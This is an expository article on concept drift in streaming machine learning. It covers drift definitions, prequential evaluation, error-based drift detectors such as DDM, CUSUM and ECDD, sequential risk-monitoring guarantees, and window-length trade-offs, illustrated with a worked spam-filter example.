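# Concept drift: detecting and adapting to change in streaming machine learning, and what carries over to AI values

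## What is concept drift, and how does a model learn from a data stream?

Concept drift is change over time in the data a machine-learning model learns from, especially in the relation between the inputs it receives and the labels it has to predict. In a spam filter, the textbook example, the inputs are properties of a message, such as its sender, its wording and whether it contains a link, and the label is "spam" or "not spam". A filter that learned from last year's mail will make more mistakes this year if spammers have changed their methods or users have changed their minds about which messages they want. Models that detect card fraud, forecast demand or predict whether a borrower will repay have the same problem.

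Research on concept drift covers how to detect such a change, identify what has changed, and keep a model accurate in the meantime. Most of it concerns predictive models that run on continuous data streams. A newer and far less settled question is whether the concepts that an AI system's values depend on, such as harm or consent, can shift in a comparable way, and which existing methods would detect the shift.

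Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits the term to Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger, who built a program called STAGGER in the 1980s. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, gave the example of a fox that must revise its idea of a rabbit as the rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and loses the brown in winter. They also described a problem the field still faces, which is that a failed prediction may be due to noise in the data or may be the first sign that the concept has changed. STAGGER held a set of simple descriptions, such as "the colour is red", each with two weights. One weight measured how much a match raised the odds that an example belonged to the concept, and the other measured how much a mismatch lowered them. The program adjusted the weights after every example and, after errors, built compound descriptions with "and",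 "or" and "not". In a test described in *Beyond incremental processing*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) changed the definition of the target twice, from red and squarish objects to small or circular ones and then to blue or green ones. STAGGER's performance fell right after each change, but it then found the new definition. In the 1990s, Widmer and Kubat's FLORA programs learned from a window of recent examples. Two decades later, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, brought together work from separate communities that had often invented the same strategy under different names.

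### Learning one example at a time

In ordinary offline training, the whole dataset is available before training starts, and the model is put to use after training ends. With a data stream, training can't wait for the whole dataset, because examples arrive in order, often quickly and possibly without end, and no learner can keep them all. Gama and colleagues say that a model learning from a stream should respond to drift as soon as possible, avoid mistaking noise for drift, and process each example before the next one arrives, within a fixed amount of memory. Strict streaming algorithms usually see each example once, while less strict ones keep a small store of old examples to reuse.

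A model learns from a data stream in a loop. An input arrives, and the current model predicts its label. When the true label arrives some time later, the learner compares it with the prediction and either updates the model or leaves it unchanged. The delay depends on the application. A shop can check a forecast of today's sales tomorrow, whereas a lender predicting bankruptcy within a year has to wait the year. Meanwhile, the model keeps making predictions, and the learner can't yet check the recent ones.

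This order of events also determines how to test a model. Cross-validation, the usual way to estimate accuracy, repeatedly splits a dataset into parts for training and parts for testing. On a stream, this would mix up the order in time, so a model could be trained on data from March and tested on data from February. A separate test set is also hard to build, because its examples would have to come from the concept in force at the time of the test, and on real data nobody may know which examples those are. Stream researchers therefore use prequential evaluation, also known as "test then train", in which the model predicts the label of each new example, the evaluator records whether the prediction was right, and the model then trains on that example. If f(ŷ, y) is the loss from predicting ŷ when the truth is y, the prequential error is the sum of f over all examples so far, usually divided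 by their number. Every example serves as a test on unseen data, so none has to be set aside for testing.

The running average can hide a drop in accuracy after drift. Suppose a filter is right about 85% of the time on its first 10,000 messages and then, after a change, about 60% of the time on the next 1,000. Its average over the whole stream is still close to 83%. To make such drops easier to see, evaluators average over only a window of recent examples or give older results less and less weight. A prequential score also comes from a single run through the stream in one order, and a method may happen to suit that order. To address this, Gama and colleagues mention repeating the test on reshuffled copies of the stream in which examples that were close together in time stay close together.

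### What has to change

To say that a concept has drifted, we need to define "concept", and the obvious definitions work badly. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) starts from the classical view that a concept is a set of things, such as everything that is spam. If the members of the set are types of message, defined by their features, then two messages with identical features must always have the same label, but in many applications they don't. If the members are individual messages, then this month's set shares no members with last month's, because each message arrives only once, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether the concept had changed.

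The concept at time t is the joint distribution P_t(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of input X and label Y at that time. Concept drift occurs between times t and u if P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y). This definition is broader than the everyday sense of "concept". For example, if spam becomes more common, the joint distribution changes and the concept has drifted, even though people still agree on what spam is.

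The joint distribution P(X, Y) is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X), how probable each label is given the input. Real drift is a change in P(Y | X), while virtual drift is a change in P(X) alone. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) add the case in which both change together, which they note is common in practice.

Gama and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reader who is looking for a flat and wants news about dwelling houses but not holiday homes. If the news site gets a new editor, the style of the articles changes but the reader's interests stay the same. Real drift happens if the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, because articles about holiday homes become relevant and those about dwelling houses become irrelevant, even if the articles themselves haven't changed.

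"Virtual drift" has had several meanings since the early 1990s, and some authors apply it to any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y | X) also changes. Webb and colleagues call any change in P(X) "covariate drift" and use "pure covariate drift" only when P(Y | X) stays the same. The strict sense is more useful because it identifies changes that don't alter the right answer for any input.

### A spam filter under two kinds of drift

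In an example mailbox, half of all messages contain a link. Of the messages with a link, 80% are spam; of the rest, 10% are. A simple filter marks every message with a link as spam and lets the rest through. It correctly classifies 80% of the messages with a link and 90% of the others, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 85%. No other rule based only on links is more accurate. The table compares this starting point with one case of each kind of drift.

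| | Messages with a link | Spam among link messages | Spam among the rest | Accuracy of "link means spam" | Accuracy of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 50% | 80% | 10% | 85% | 85% |
| After real drift | 50% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| After virtual drift | 90% | 80% | 10% | 81% | 81% |

In the real drift, the spam share among link messages falls from 80% to 30%. The filter is now wrong about most of the messages it blocks, and its accuracy drops to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 60%. Blocking nothing would be right 80% of the time, so a learner that switches to that rule gains 20 percentage points.

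In the virtual drift, link messages grow from half of the stream to nine tenths, but each kind of message is as likely to be spam as before. Accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 81%, because the filter was always less reliable on link messages. Its rule is still the best one for this feature, so retraining on it would recover none of the four lost points.

The two cases also differ in what an observer can detect without labels. After the real drift, half of the messages still contain a link, so tests that need no labels can catch the virtual drift here but not the real one. Accuracy can also fail to reveal real drift. If the spam share had fallen from 80% to 70% among messages with links and from 10% to zero among the others, the relation between input and label would have changed for both groups, but the filter would still be right 85% of the time. *One or Two Things We know about Concept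 Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes the relationship between a model's loss and real drift as vague and dependent on the type of model.

Žliobaitė doubted that the distinction matters in practice, because P(Y | X) itself depends on how inputs are distributed within each class. A variation on the mailbox example partly supports this. At the start, 45 of 100 messages are legitimate and have no link. Suppose the senders of 30 of those messages begin to include a link, perhaps in their signatures, while the spammers do nothing new. Messages with links now make up 80% of the mail, but the spam share among them has dropped from 80% to 50%, and the filter's accuracy falls to 55%. The change in how legitimate senders write has both shifted the inputs and changed what a link indicates.

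The terms "real drift" and "virtual drift" describe changes in distributions, though it is easy to apply them to the causes of those changes instead. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give card fraud as a case where both occur, and label the change in customers' holiday spending as real drift and the fraudsters' new tactics as virtual. The opposite labels would fit at least as well, and either change could easily produce both kinds of drift. The distinction does help determine whether a better rule now exists, but only if the model was right about all kinds of input to begin with. A model that saw few examples of some kind of input may have learned to handle it badly, and if such examples become common, retraining will help even though the drift is purely virtual.

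### How change unfolds

A second classification describes how drift unfolds over time. In abrupt drift, one concept replaces another almost at once, as when a factory swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. In incremental drift, the concept passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor wears out and its readings slowly shift. In gradual drift, the old and new concepts alternate for a while as the new one slowly takes over, as when a reader's interest moves from flats to holiday homes but keeps returning to flats. In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns, as when an old fashion comes back.

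What counts as abrupt depends on the scale of the application, and Webb and colleagues leave the maximum length of an abrupt transition as a parameter for the user to set. Gradual and incremental drift are also closer than their descriptions suggest. In a gradual drift the distribution at time t is a mixture, (1 − f) × P_old + f × P_new, where f climbs from 0 to 1. If the mailbox above drifts in this way from 80% to 30% spam among link messages, then at the halfway point the share is 55%, and the sequence of values looks just like an incremental slide. The sensor shows where the two part company. A plant that switches back and forth between an old and a new sensor gets readings typical of one or the other, while a sensor that wears out produces readings typical of neither. (Webb and colleagues call the mixture "probabilistic drift" and apply "gradual" to any transition in small steps, so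 the terms need checking from paper to paper.)

Authors disagree about whether seasonal change counts as drift. Žliobaitė excludes periodic change when its timing is known, because the data can then be divided by season and a separate model learned for each, but includes it when the timing is uncertain. For example, ice-cream sales rise every summer, but the date depends on the weather. Webb and colleagues count both as drift. They also measure change in two ways, by the distance between the distributions at the start and end of a period, and by the length of the path between them. Over a full year, seasonal change can follow a long path and end where it began, so comparing this January with last January would not reveal it.

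A single odd example is an outlier and calls for no adaptation. A brief run of examples from another concept is harder to handle. Webb and colleagues cite online sales on Cyber Monday, the Monday after Thanksgiving in the United States. If a shop's model adapts to that day and cannot restore its earlier state, it may perform worse on Tuesday than if it had not adapted.

### Drift as dependence on time

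Concept drift means that the distribution at one time differs from the distribution at another, but this definition is hard to apply to a set of data. Under the usual definition for samples, a sample has drift if any two of its examples come from different distributions. Hinder and colleagues object that this makes drift a property of the sample rather than the source, so two people who sample the same source over the same period at different rates may get different answers. For example, suppose a mailbox receives business mail by day and bulk mail by night. Someone who collects one message every noon has a sample without drift, while someone who collects one every hour has a sample with drift.

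Their remedy is to define drift as a property of the process that generates the data. A drift process has two parts: a distribution P_T over observation times, and a data distribution D_t for every moment t. The process has drift if two times drawn independently from P_T have a nonzero probability of having different data distributions. By this definition, the mailbox has drift regardless of what anyone collects from it, even though the noon sample doesn't show it. Differences too brief for any observation to fall within them do not count. The definition still depends on when observations can occur, but P_T makes that dependence explicit. A system that can only receive mail at noon has a different P_T and therefore no drift. One can also draw fresh samples from a process, whereas there is no sensible way to do so from a fixed sample.

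The definition leads to a compact restatement. Attach to each example the time of its arrival and treat that time, T, as one more variable. There is no drift exactly when the data and T are statistically independent, which means that knowing what an example looks like is no help in guessing when it arrived. For labelled data, "the data" means the pair (X, Y). And there is no real drift exactly when Y and T are independent given X: once the input is known, the label holds no further information about the time. (The preprint words this second condition the wrong way round and equates real drift with independence; its definitions imply dependence.)

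The spam example illustrates both conditions. If we mix equal numbers of messages from before and after the real drift, a message with a link is equally likely to come from either period. If we then learn that the message is spam, the probability that it came from the earlier period rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. The label adds information about the period beyond what the input provides, so the drift is real. In the same mix for the virtual drift, the probability that a message with a link came from the later period is 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 64%, so the inputs depend on time. Learning that the message is spam does not change this probability.

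With this restatement, any test for statistical independence can serve as a test for drift. Hinder and colleagues also give another equivalent definition, that a process has drift exactly when two windows of time have different average distributions. This justifies the most common procedure in the field, which compares recent data with a reference window of older data. But the equivalence guarantees only that some pair of windows will differ. In the mailbox where day and night mail differ, two windows of one full day each would have the same average distribution.

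### Adapting with and without an alarm

Learners respond to drift in one of two ways. In active adaptation, a drift detector monitors the stream, and the model changes when the detector raises an alarm. In passive adaptation, the model keeps updating on new examples without checking whether drift has occurred. Gama and colleagues call these approaches "informed" and "blind", and Žliobaitė calls them "trigger based" and "evolving".

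According to Gama and colleagues, the weakness of the passive approach is that it forgets at a constant speed, whether or not anything is changing. Suppose the spam filter decides about links by majority vote among the last 1,000 link messages. If the spam share drops abruptly from 80% to 30%, the filter will keep treating links as a sign of spam until about 600 new link messages have arrived. If half of all mail contains links, the filter will use the outdated rule for about 1,200 messages. With a shorter memory, it would react sooner, but chance variation would mislead it more easily in quiet periods. Khan and Sadaoui find passive methods useful for gradual and incremental drift, although these methods require constant computation.

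As soon as the alarm sounds, an active learner can discard the old messages and rebuild the rule from those that arrive afterward, or it can repair only the part of the model that needs it. Gama and colleagues mention spammers who began using phrases, such as "Facebook support", that had previously marked legitimate mail. This affected only a small part of the mail, so a decision tree, which sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no questions, can replace the branch that handles such messages and keep the rest. The learner depends on the detector, because a late alarm leaves the obsolete rule in use and a false one makes the learner discard good data and start again from very little.

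The choice also depends on what the operator wants. Hinder and colleagues distinguish keeping a model accurate from monitoring, where a person needs to know that something has changed, such as a machine failing or a sensor degrading. A passive learner may be very good at staying accurate but useless for monitoring, because it can follow an entire change without signalling that anything changed.

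## How can a model's errors reveal that a concept has changed?

An active learner needs a drift detector, and prequential evaluation already supplies the data by recording a 0 for each correct prediction and a 1 for each error. While nothing changes, these numbers behave roughly like tosses of a biased coin, where the chance of a 1 is the model's error rate. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) gives the usual argument for inferring drift from errors. A model that learns from an unchanging source should make fewer mistakes as it sees more examples, so a marked rise in errors suggests that what it learned no longer holds.

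After every example, the detector must either raise an alarm or wait for more evidence. Statisticians call this sequential testing, and reducing false alarms always means taking longer to detect a real change. Suppose a spam filter is normally wrong about 10% of the time, and a crude detector counts its errors in each block of 20 messages. If five errors in a block trigger an alarm, there is a false alarm about every 460 messages while the error rate stays at 10%, and a jump to 30% is detected after about 26 messages on average. If the threshold is seven errors, false alarms come only about every 8,400 messages, but the average delay roughly doubles to 51 messages.

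An alarm is hard to interpret without knowing the detector's average run length, which is the mean number of examples it processes before raising an alarm when nothing has changed. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, imagine a detector that reports five changes in 500 examples. If its average run length is 100, all five may well be false, but if it is 5,000, most are probably real. According to *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025), designers of control charts, the tools factories use to monitor production, often aim for an average run length of 200 to 370.

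### Adding up the excess

Counting in separate blocks wastes information, because the errors at the end of one block do not carry over into the next. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Let x_t be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, let p₀ be the normal error rate, and let a be a small allowance for harmless variation. The total starts at zero and follows the rule S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − p₀ − a). The detector raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h, then resets the total to zero.

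With p₀ = 0.10 and a = 0.05, each error adds 0.85 to the total and each correct prediction subtracts 0.15. While the error rate stays at 10%, the total loses 0.05 per message on average, so it keeps falling back to zero. At a 30% error rate, it gains 0.15 per message on average and passes a threshold of 10 after about 67 messages. Doubling the threshold doubles this delay, but the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the threshold, so a modest extra delay prevents many false alarms. The floor at zero stops earlier correct predictions from offsetting recent errors.

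CUSUM requires the normal error rate, p₀, which is rarely known for a model on a stream. The Page-Hinkley test replaces p₀ with the running average of the errors so far. It adds up x_i − x̄_i − a, where x̄_i is the average at example i, and the sum can fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the sum is more than h above its lowest value so far, then resets the sum, the minimum and the average. (With a fixed p₀ in place of the average, this is the same calculation as CUSUM.) The test is slower to detect a change that comes early, because the new errors quickly raise the average. The jump to 30% takes about 70 messages to detect after 1,000 messages at the normal error rate, but about 125 after only 100.

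### DDM and the cost of a long calm

João Gama and co-authors proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. According to Lu and colleagues, it was the first drift detector with both a warning level and a drift level. DDM computes the error rate p_t over all t examples since the last reset, and its standard error, s_t = √(p_t(1 − p_t)/t). It also stores the values of p_t and s_t from when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. DDM starts a warning when p_t + s_t reaches p_min + 2s_min, and signals drift when p_t + s_t reaches p_min + 3s_min. After signaling drift, it clears its counts and minima and starts again.

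Suppose the spam filter has made 100 errors in its first 1,000 messages. The error rate is 0.10 and its standard error is 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.1285. The filter then starts to misclassify 30% of new messages. After 50 more messages, we expect 115 errors in 1,050, which gives an overall error rate of 0.1095 and a standard error of 0.0096. Their sum just reaches the warning level. After about 105 messages, we expect between 131 and 132 errors in 1,105, and the sum reaches the drift level. These are expected counts, so in any single stream the alarm will come earlier or later by chance. DDM adds the standard error s_t to the overall error rate before comparing it with the threshold, so the rate has to rise by only about two standard errors, not three, to reach the drift level.

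If the same jump comes after 10,000 calm messages, the standard error has shrunk to 0.003 and the drift level to 0.109. The alarm takes about 310 messages, even though the threshold is now much closer to the normal rate, because p_t averages over everything since the last reset and the 10,000 old results dilute each new error. The number of surplus errors needed to trigger the alarm grows with the square root of the number of old examples. Here the delay is about three times that square root, so after a million calm messages it would be about 3,000 messages.

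The Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM), published in 2017, addresses this problem. When a stable period becomes very long, RDDM discards the oldest results and recalculates DDM's statistics from a smaller number of recent ones. If it kept only the last 1,000 of the 10,000 calm messages, the jump would again trigger an alarm after about 105 messages. RDDM also raises an alarm when a warning lasts too long, since a long warning may be a sign of slow drift.

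### Distances, moving averages and windows

EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method, counts the examples between consecutive errors. It computes the mean of this distance, p′_t, and its standard deviation, σ′_t, then divides the current value of p′_t + 2σ′_t by the highest value so far. Khan and Sadaoui give the recommended thresholds for this ratio as 0.95 for a warning and 0.90 for an alarm. After an alarm, EDDM resets the classifier and the stored maximum. They recommend EDDM over DDM for moderately gradual drift but not for sudden drift, and note that noise easily causes false alarms.

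EDDM's formula makes it sensitive to noise. At a 10% error rate, the mean distance between errors is 10 examples, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. After 100 errors, the estimated mean still has a standard error of nearly 1, or about a tenth of its value. A drop of a tenth is also enough to trigger an alarm, and EDDM's threshold, unlike DDM's, does not depend on how many examples support the estimate.

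Ross and colleagues wanted a detector whose average run length the user could choose in advance. Their method, ECDD, uses an exponentially weighted moving average, Z_t = (1 − λ)Z_{t−1} + λx_t, so the influence of each result x_t fades with every new example. They recommend λ = 0.2. ECDD compares Z_t with the plain average of all errors so far, p̂_t, and raises an alarm when Z_t > p̂_t + L_tσ_t. The standard deviation of Z_t, σ_t, is close to √(p̂_t(1 − p̂_t)λ/(2 − λ)) after the first few examples. The multiplier L_t depends on the chosen run length and the current error rate. Finding L_t takes long simulations, so they ran these beforehand and fitted a formula that gives it immediately.

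For a 10% error rate and a run length of 400, their formula gives a multiplier of about 3.36. The standard deviation of Z_t is 0.1, so the limit is about 0.44. Starting from its normal value of 0.10, Z_t rises to 0.28 after one error, 0.42 after two in a row and 0.54 after three, which triggers an alarm. At a 30% error rate, three consecutive errors take about 50 messages to appear on average, and other clusters of errors can trigger the alarm sooner. Z_t depends almost entirely on the last couple of dozen messages, so 10,000 messages without drift do not slow it down as they slow DDM, but they do produce about 25 false alarms at this setting.

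The best run length depends on how often the concept changes. Ross and colleagues tested run lengths of 100 and 600 on artificial streams in which the two classes swapped labels partway through. With a simple linear classifier and a swap after 50 examples, the short run length raised accuracy from 59% to 63% on one stream. With a swap after 200 examples, the long run length did as well or slightly better, because each false alarm made the classifier restart from nothing.

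HDDM and FHDDM set their thresholds with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ, the probability of error that the user accepts, gives ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The bound holds for any distribution of the values, so neither method needs to assume a bell curve.

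The basic version of HDDM looks for a cut in the error record, at the point where the average error plus its Hoeffding margin was lowest. It then compares the n results before the cut with the m results after it, and raises an alarm when the later average is higher by at least √(ln(1/δ)(1/n + 1/m)/2). With δ = 0.001 and the cut at the true change, the jump from 10% to 30% takes about 95 messages to detect after 1,000 calm ones and about 87 after 10,000. More old data give HDDM a better baseline, and the cut prevents them from diluting the new errors. A second version gives recent results more weight. After an alarm, HDDM discards the old record. (ADWIN, which belongs to the question of how much past data to keep, tests many possible cuts.)

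FHDDM computes the error rate only over a sliding window of the last n predictions, and raises an alarm when this rate exceeds the lowest one recorded by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). It then empties the window and resets the minimum. With n = 100 and δ = 0.001, the margin is 0.186. If the recorded minimum is 10%, the jump to 30% triggers an alarm after roughly 93 messages, while a lasting rise to 25% would on average stay within the margin, however long it continued. Over a long stable period, though, some window will by chance contain far fewer than ten errors, and this lower minimum makes both true and false alarms more likely.

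### From a warning to a new model

An alarm comes later than the change, so some of the data that the learner needs for the new concept have already passed. DDM uses its warning level to save some of these data. When it enters the warning zone, it begins training a second model on the incoming examples while the old model continues to make predictions. If the alarm follows, the second model takes over. In the worked example above, the warning comes after 50 messages and the alarm after 105, so the new filter has trained on about 55 messages from the new concept when it takes over, but not on the first 50.

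ECDD can use the same arrangement, with a warning level at half its usual multiplier. It stores the examples that arrive after a warning, retrains the classifier on them if an alarm follows, and discards them if Z_t drops back below the warning level. Ross and colleagues found that fewer than ten stored examples were enough to improve accuracy. They describe the factor of one half as somewhat arbitrary. With a low warning level, ECDD stores more examples of the new concept when detection is slow, but if the warning begins before the change, it also retrains the classifier on examples of the old concept.

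### Guarantees that hold at every moment

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of error in a single comparison, but a detector makes a comparison after every example. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) drew sequences of zeros and ones with a known average and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong about that often when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they kept checking it as new data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%. Dividing the permitted chance of error among all the checks restores the guarantee, but makes the bound too conservative to detect changes well.

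One method tests whether a deployed model's risk, meaning its expected loss, has risen by more than ε, the largest increase that the operator will tolerate. It uses a labelled sample of the original data to compute an upper bound U on the original risk. As labelled examples arrive after deployment, it updates a lower bound L_t on the current risk and raises an alarm when L_t > U + ε. The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that they are all correct at once with a chosen probability, however long monitoring lasts. If the risk never rises by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, a limit chosen in advance.

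The tolerance lets the method ignore changes that do little damage. In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. They set the alarm for a 10% increase in errors. Shifting the digits within the image did the most damage, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person.

The guarantee assumes that the loss has a known upper limit, that the examples are independent, and that true labels arrive for at least some of them, even if late. The distribution may keep changing after deployment, but then the guarantee concerns the average risk since monitoring began, so the method can be very slow to detect a change. Suppose the alarm requires an average error of 17.5%, and the filter has a 10% error rate for 10,000 messages before it jumps to 30%. Even if the bound is tight, the average will take another 6,000 messages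 to reach 17.5%.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether a model's current expected loss exceeds a limit r by simulating a gambler who bets that it does. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After each prediction, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ_t(z_t − r), where z_t is the model's loss, which must lie between 0 and 1, and the stake λ_t may depend only on earlier results. If the expected loss, given the past, always stays at or below r, no choice of stakes makes the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so the test raises an alarm at that level. The method needs the true label after each prediction but makes no assumption about how the data shift. Timans and colleagues also run many such tests side by side, one for each possible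 setting of a model's decision threshold. The guarantee covers each setting separately, so it doesn't extend to an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting looks best.

Suppose the spam filter's limit is 15%, the stake is 1 and δ is 5%, so the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. An error multiplies the wealth by 1.85 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.85. If the error rate is 30% from the start, the wealth typically reaches 20 in about 42 messages. If 1,000 calm messages come first, the gambler loses almost everything during them and then needs about 1,240 messages at the higher rate to reach 20. Smaller stakes during the calm would reduce the loss, but the gambler has to choose them without knowing when the change will come.

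Conformal test martingales use the same betting argument to test whether the data have changed at all. Each example receives a score, such as the size of the model's error on it, and the detector ranks the newest score among all the scores so far. If the order of the examples carries no information, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that some ranks will come up more often than others, and the detector raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. The guarantee holds for any distribution, but it covers only false alarms raised when nothing has changed, so even a harmless shift can set off an alarm without violating the guarantee.

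Podkopaev and Ramdas found these martingales unreliable in simulations. When a harmful shift happened before monitoring began, the wealth did not grow, because there were no older examples to compare with the new ones. When 100 examples from the old distribution came first, most runs still missed the shift. The martingales also responded similarly to slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift. The pool used for ranking fills up with new examples, so the changed data gradually become the norm. *WATCH* (2025) reweights the examples so that the test can accommodate some distribution shifts.

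Two papers from autumn 2026 address the slow response after a long calm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the calm. They instead start a new gambler at every example and divide the initial wealth among the gamblers in shares that add up to no more than 1. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing, and because wealth grows exponentially, a small initial share adds little delay. In one of their simulations, the gambler who starts at example k gets a share proportional to k^−1.1. With the same shares, the spam test above would take about 180 messages to detect the change after 1,000 calm ones and about 220 after 10,000, compared with about 1,240 and 12,000 for the single gambler.

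Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, also restart the betting, but they compare each new score with a fixed reference window, which new data cannot contaminate. A finite reference sample only estimates the old distribution, so they deduct a small amount from every bet to cover the likely error. If the deduction is sufficient with 95% probability and the test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 9.75%. The guarantee assumes that, without a shift, the scores are independent and come from one continuous distribution. Liu and colleagues also prove that any method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must have a detection delay that grows at least with the logarithm of the time before the change.

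A user who finds this too slow can accept a weaker guarantee and control only the average run length. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that no detector can have both a finite average run length and a probability below 1 of ever raising a false alarm. If some calm streams never produce an alarm, the average is infinite, so a detector with a finite average is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Their method can provide either guarantee. It guarantees a minimum average run length if every new gambler starts with the full wealth of 1 instead of a share, and the detection delay then no longer has to grow with the length of the calm period. The choice depends on how disruptive a false alarm would be. Retraining a spam filter unnecessarily once a month may be acceptable, but stopping a production line unnecessarily usually is not. A long average can also hide early false alarms, since a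 few very long runs may outweigh many short ones.

### What the errors do not show

Real drift can leave the error rate unchanged, so a detector with statistical guarantees about that rate can still miss it. Ross and colleagues assume that every drift raises the error rate, because they consider exceptions very rare and harmless to the classifier's performance. The mailbox filter gives a reason to doubt this. Real drift left its accuracy at 85%, but the share of all mail that was legitimate and blocked rose from 10% to 15%, while missed spam disappeared. A user who loses important messages will notice. Separate detectors for the two kinds of error would catch this change, although each would have fewer examples to work with.

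The error rate can also stay the same when retraining would lower it. If a phrase that the filter ignores becomes a sure sign of spam, the filter makes no more mistakes than before, but a retrained one would make fewer. If drift makes the task easier, the error rate falls and DDM records a new minimum. DDM may then raise an alarm when the task returns to its usual difficulty, even though the model is doing no worse than it did originally.

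Severe drift in a small part of the data may go undetected. Suppose the error rate for one message in a hundred rises from 10% to 90%, perhaps because a single company has changed how it writes its invoices. The overall error rate rises only from 10% to 10.8%. After 10,000 messages without drift, DDM's drift level is 10.9%, so it would never raise an alarm if errors occurred at their expected rates.

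Errors can also increase without real drift, as they did under the mailbox's virtual drift. A detector would be right to report the drop in accuracy, but the alarm would make the learner discard a rule that was still the best one. Mislabeled examples and faulty model updates also increase errors. Errors may also come in bursts, as when one spam campaign sends hundreds of nearly identical messages. Three copies that slip through in a row would trigger ECDD at the setting described above, because its run length is calculated on the assumption that errors are independent.

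## How much of the past should a model keep?

After an alarm, a learner has to choose which stored examples to train on, and a passive learner makes the same choice continually. A short window of recent examples lets the model follow change quickly, because those examples are the most likely to come from the current concept, but a model trained on so few depends heavily on which ones happen to be in the window. A longer window makes the model more stable, but it may include examples from a concept that no longer holds, which can leave the model out of date.

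### The best window length

Learning theory can express this trade-off as a formula. Let w be the number of recent examples in the window. Let r be the most that the distribution can change from one example to the next, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Let d be the complexity of the family of rules from which the learner chooses. This is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. For example, rules that divide a plane with a straight line have a VC dimension of 3.

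Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the gap between a rule's error rate in the window and its true error rate today into two parts. The statistical error arises because the window is a finite sample, and for the whole family of rules it is at most of order √(d/w). The drift error arises because the examples come from older distributions. An example from k steps ago comes from a distribution that differs from the current one by at most kr, so the drift error is at most about rw. With constants dropped, the gap is at most

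√(d/w) + rw.

This limit applies to every rule in the family at once, so the rule with the fewest errors in the window does worse than the best rule in the family by at most twice the limit.

As the window grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where the two slopes cancel, at √d/(2w^(3/2)) = r, so the best window is w = (d/(4r²))^(1/3). Putting this back into the formula gives an error of about 1.9 × (dr)^(1/3). With d = 10 and r = 0.0001, the best window is about 630 examples.

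| Window length | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
| 315 | 0.178 | 0.032 | 0.210 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 1,260 | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.215 |
| 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.500 | 0.545 |

A window half or twice the best length raises the sum by less than 15%, so a rough guess is good enough, but a window of 5,000 nearly triples it. The formula leaves out constants, so it shows how the window should scale with the speed of drift but doesn't give exact settings. If drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times longer and the error halves.

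*New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) credits Philip Long with showing that a learner can achieve an error of order (dr)^(1/3). Barve and Long proved that no learner can achieve a better order in the worst case, so a more elaborate method can improve only the constant there.

### How much drift can a learner tolerate?

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, asked how fast a concept can drift before no learner can maintain a given accuracy. Some limit on drift is necessary. If all inputs share the same correct label, and a coin toss picks that label anew at each step, no learner can expect to be right more than half the time.

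In their model, the distribution of inputs stays fixed, the labels contain no noise, and only the true rule changes. The drift rate is the probability that two successive rules disagree about a random input. To keep its error rate below ε, the learner takes a window of order (d/ε) × log(1/ε) examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest. There may be no rule that fits the whole window, because the true rule can change while the examples are arriving. But if the drift is slow, the current true rule disagrees with only a few examples, while a rule with a true error rate above ε will very probably disagree with more. This learner can tolerate a drift rate up to a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)).

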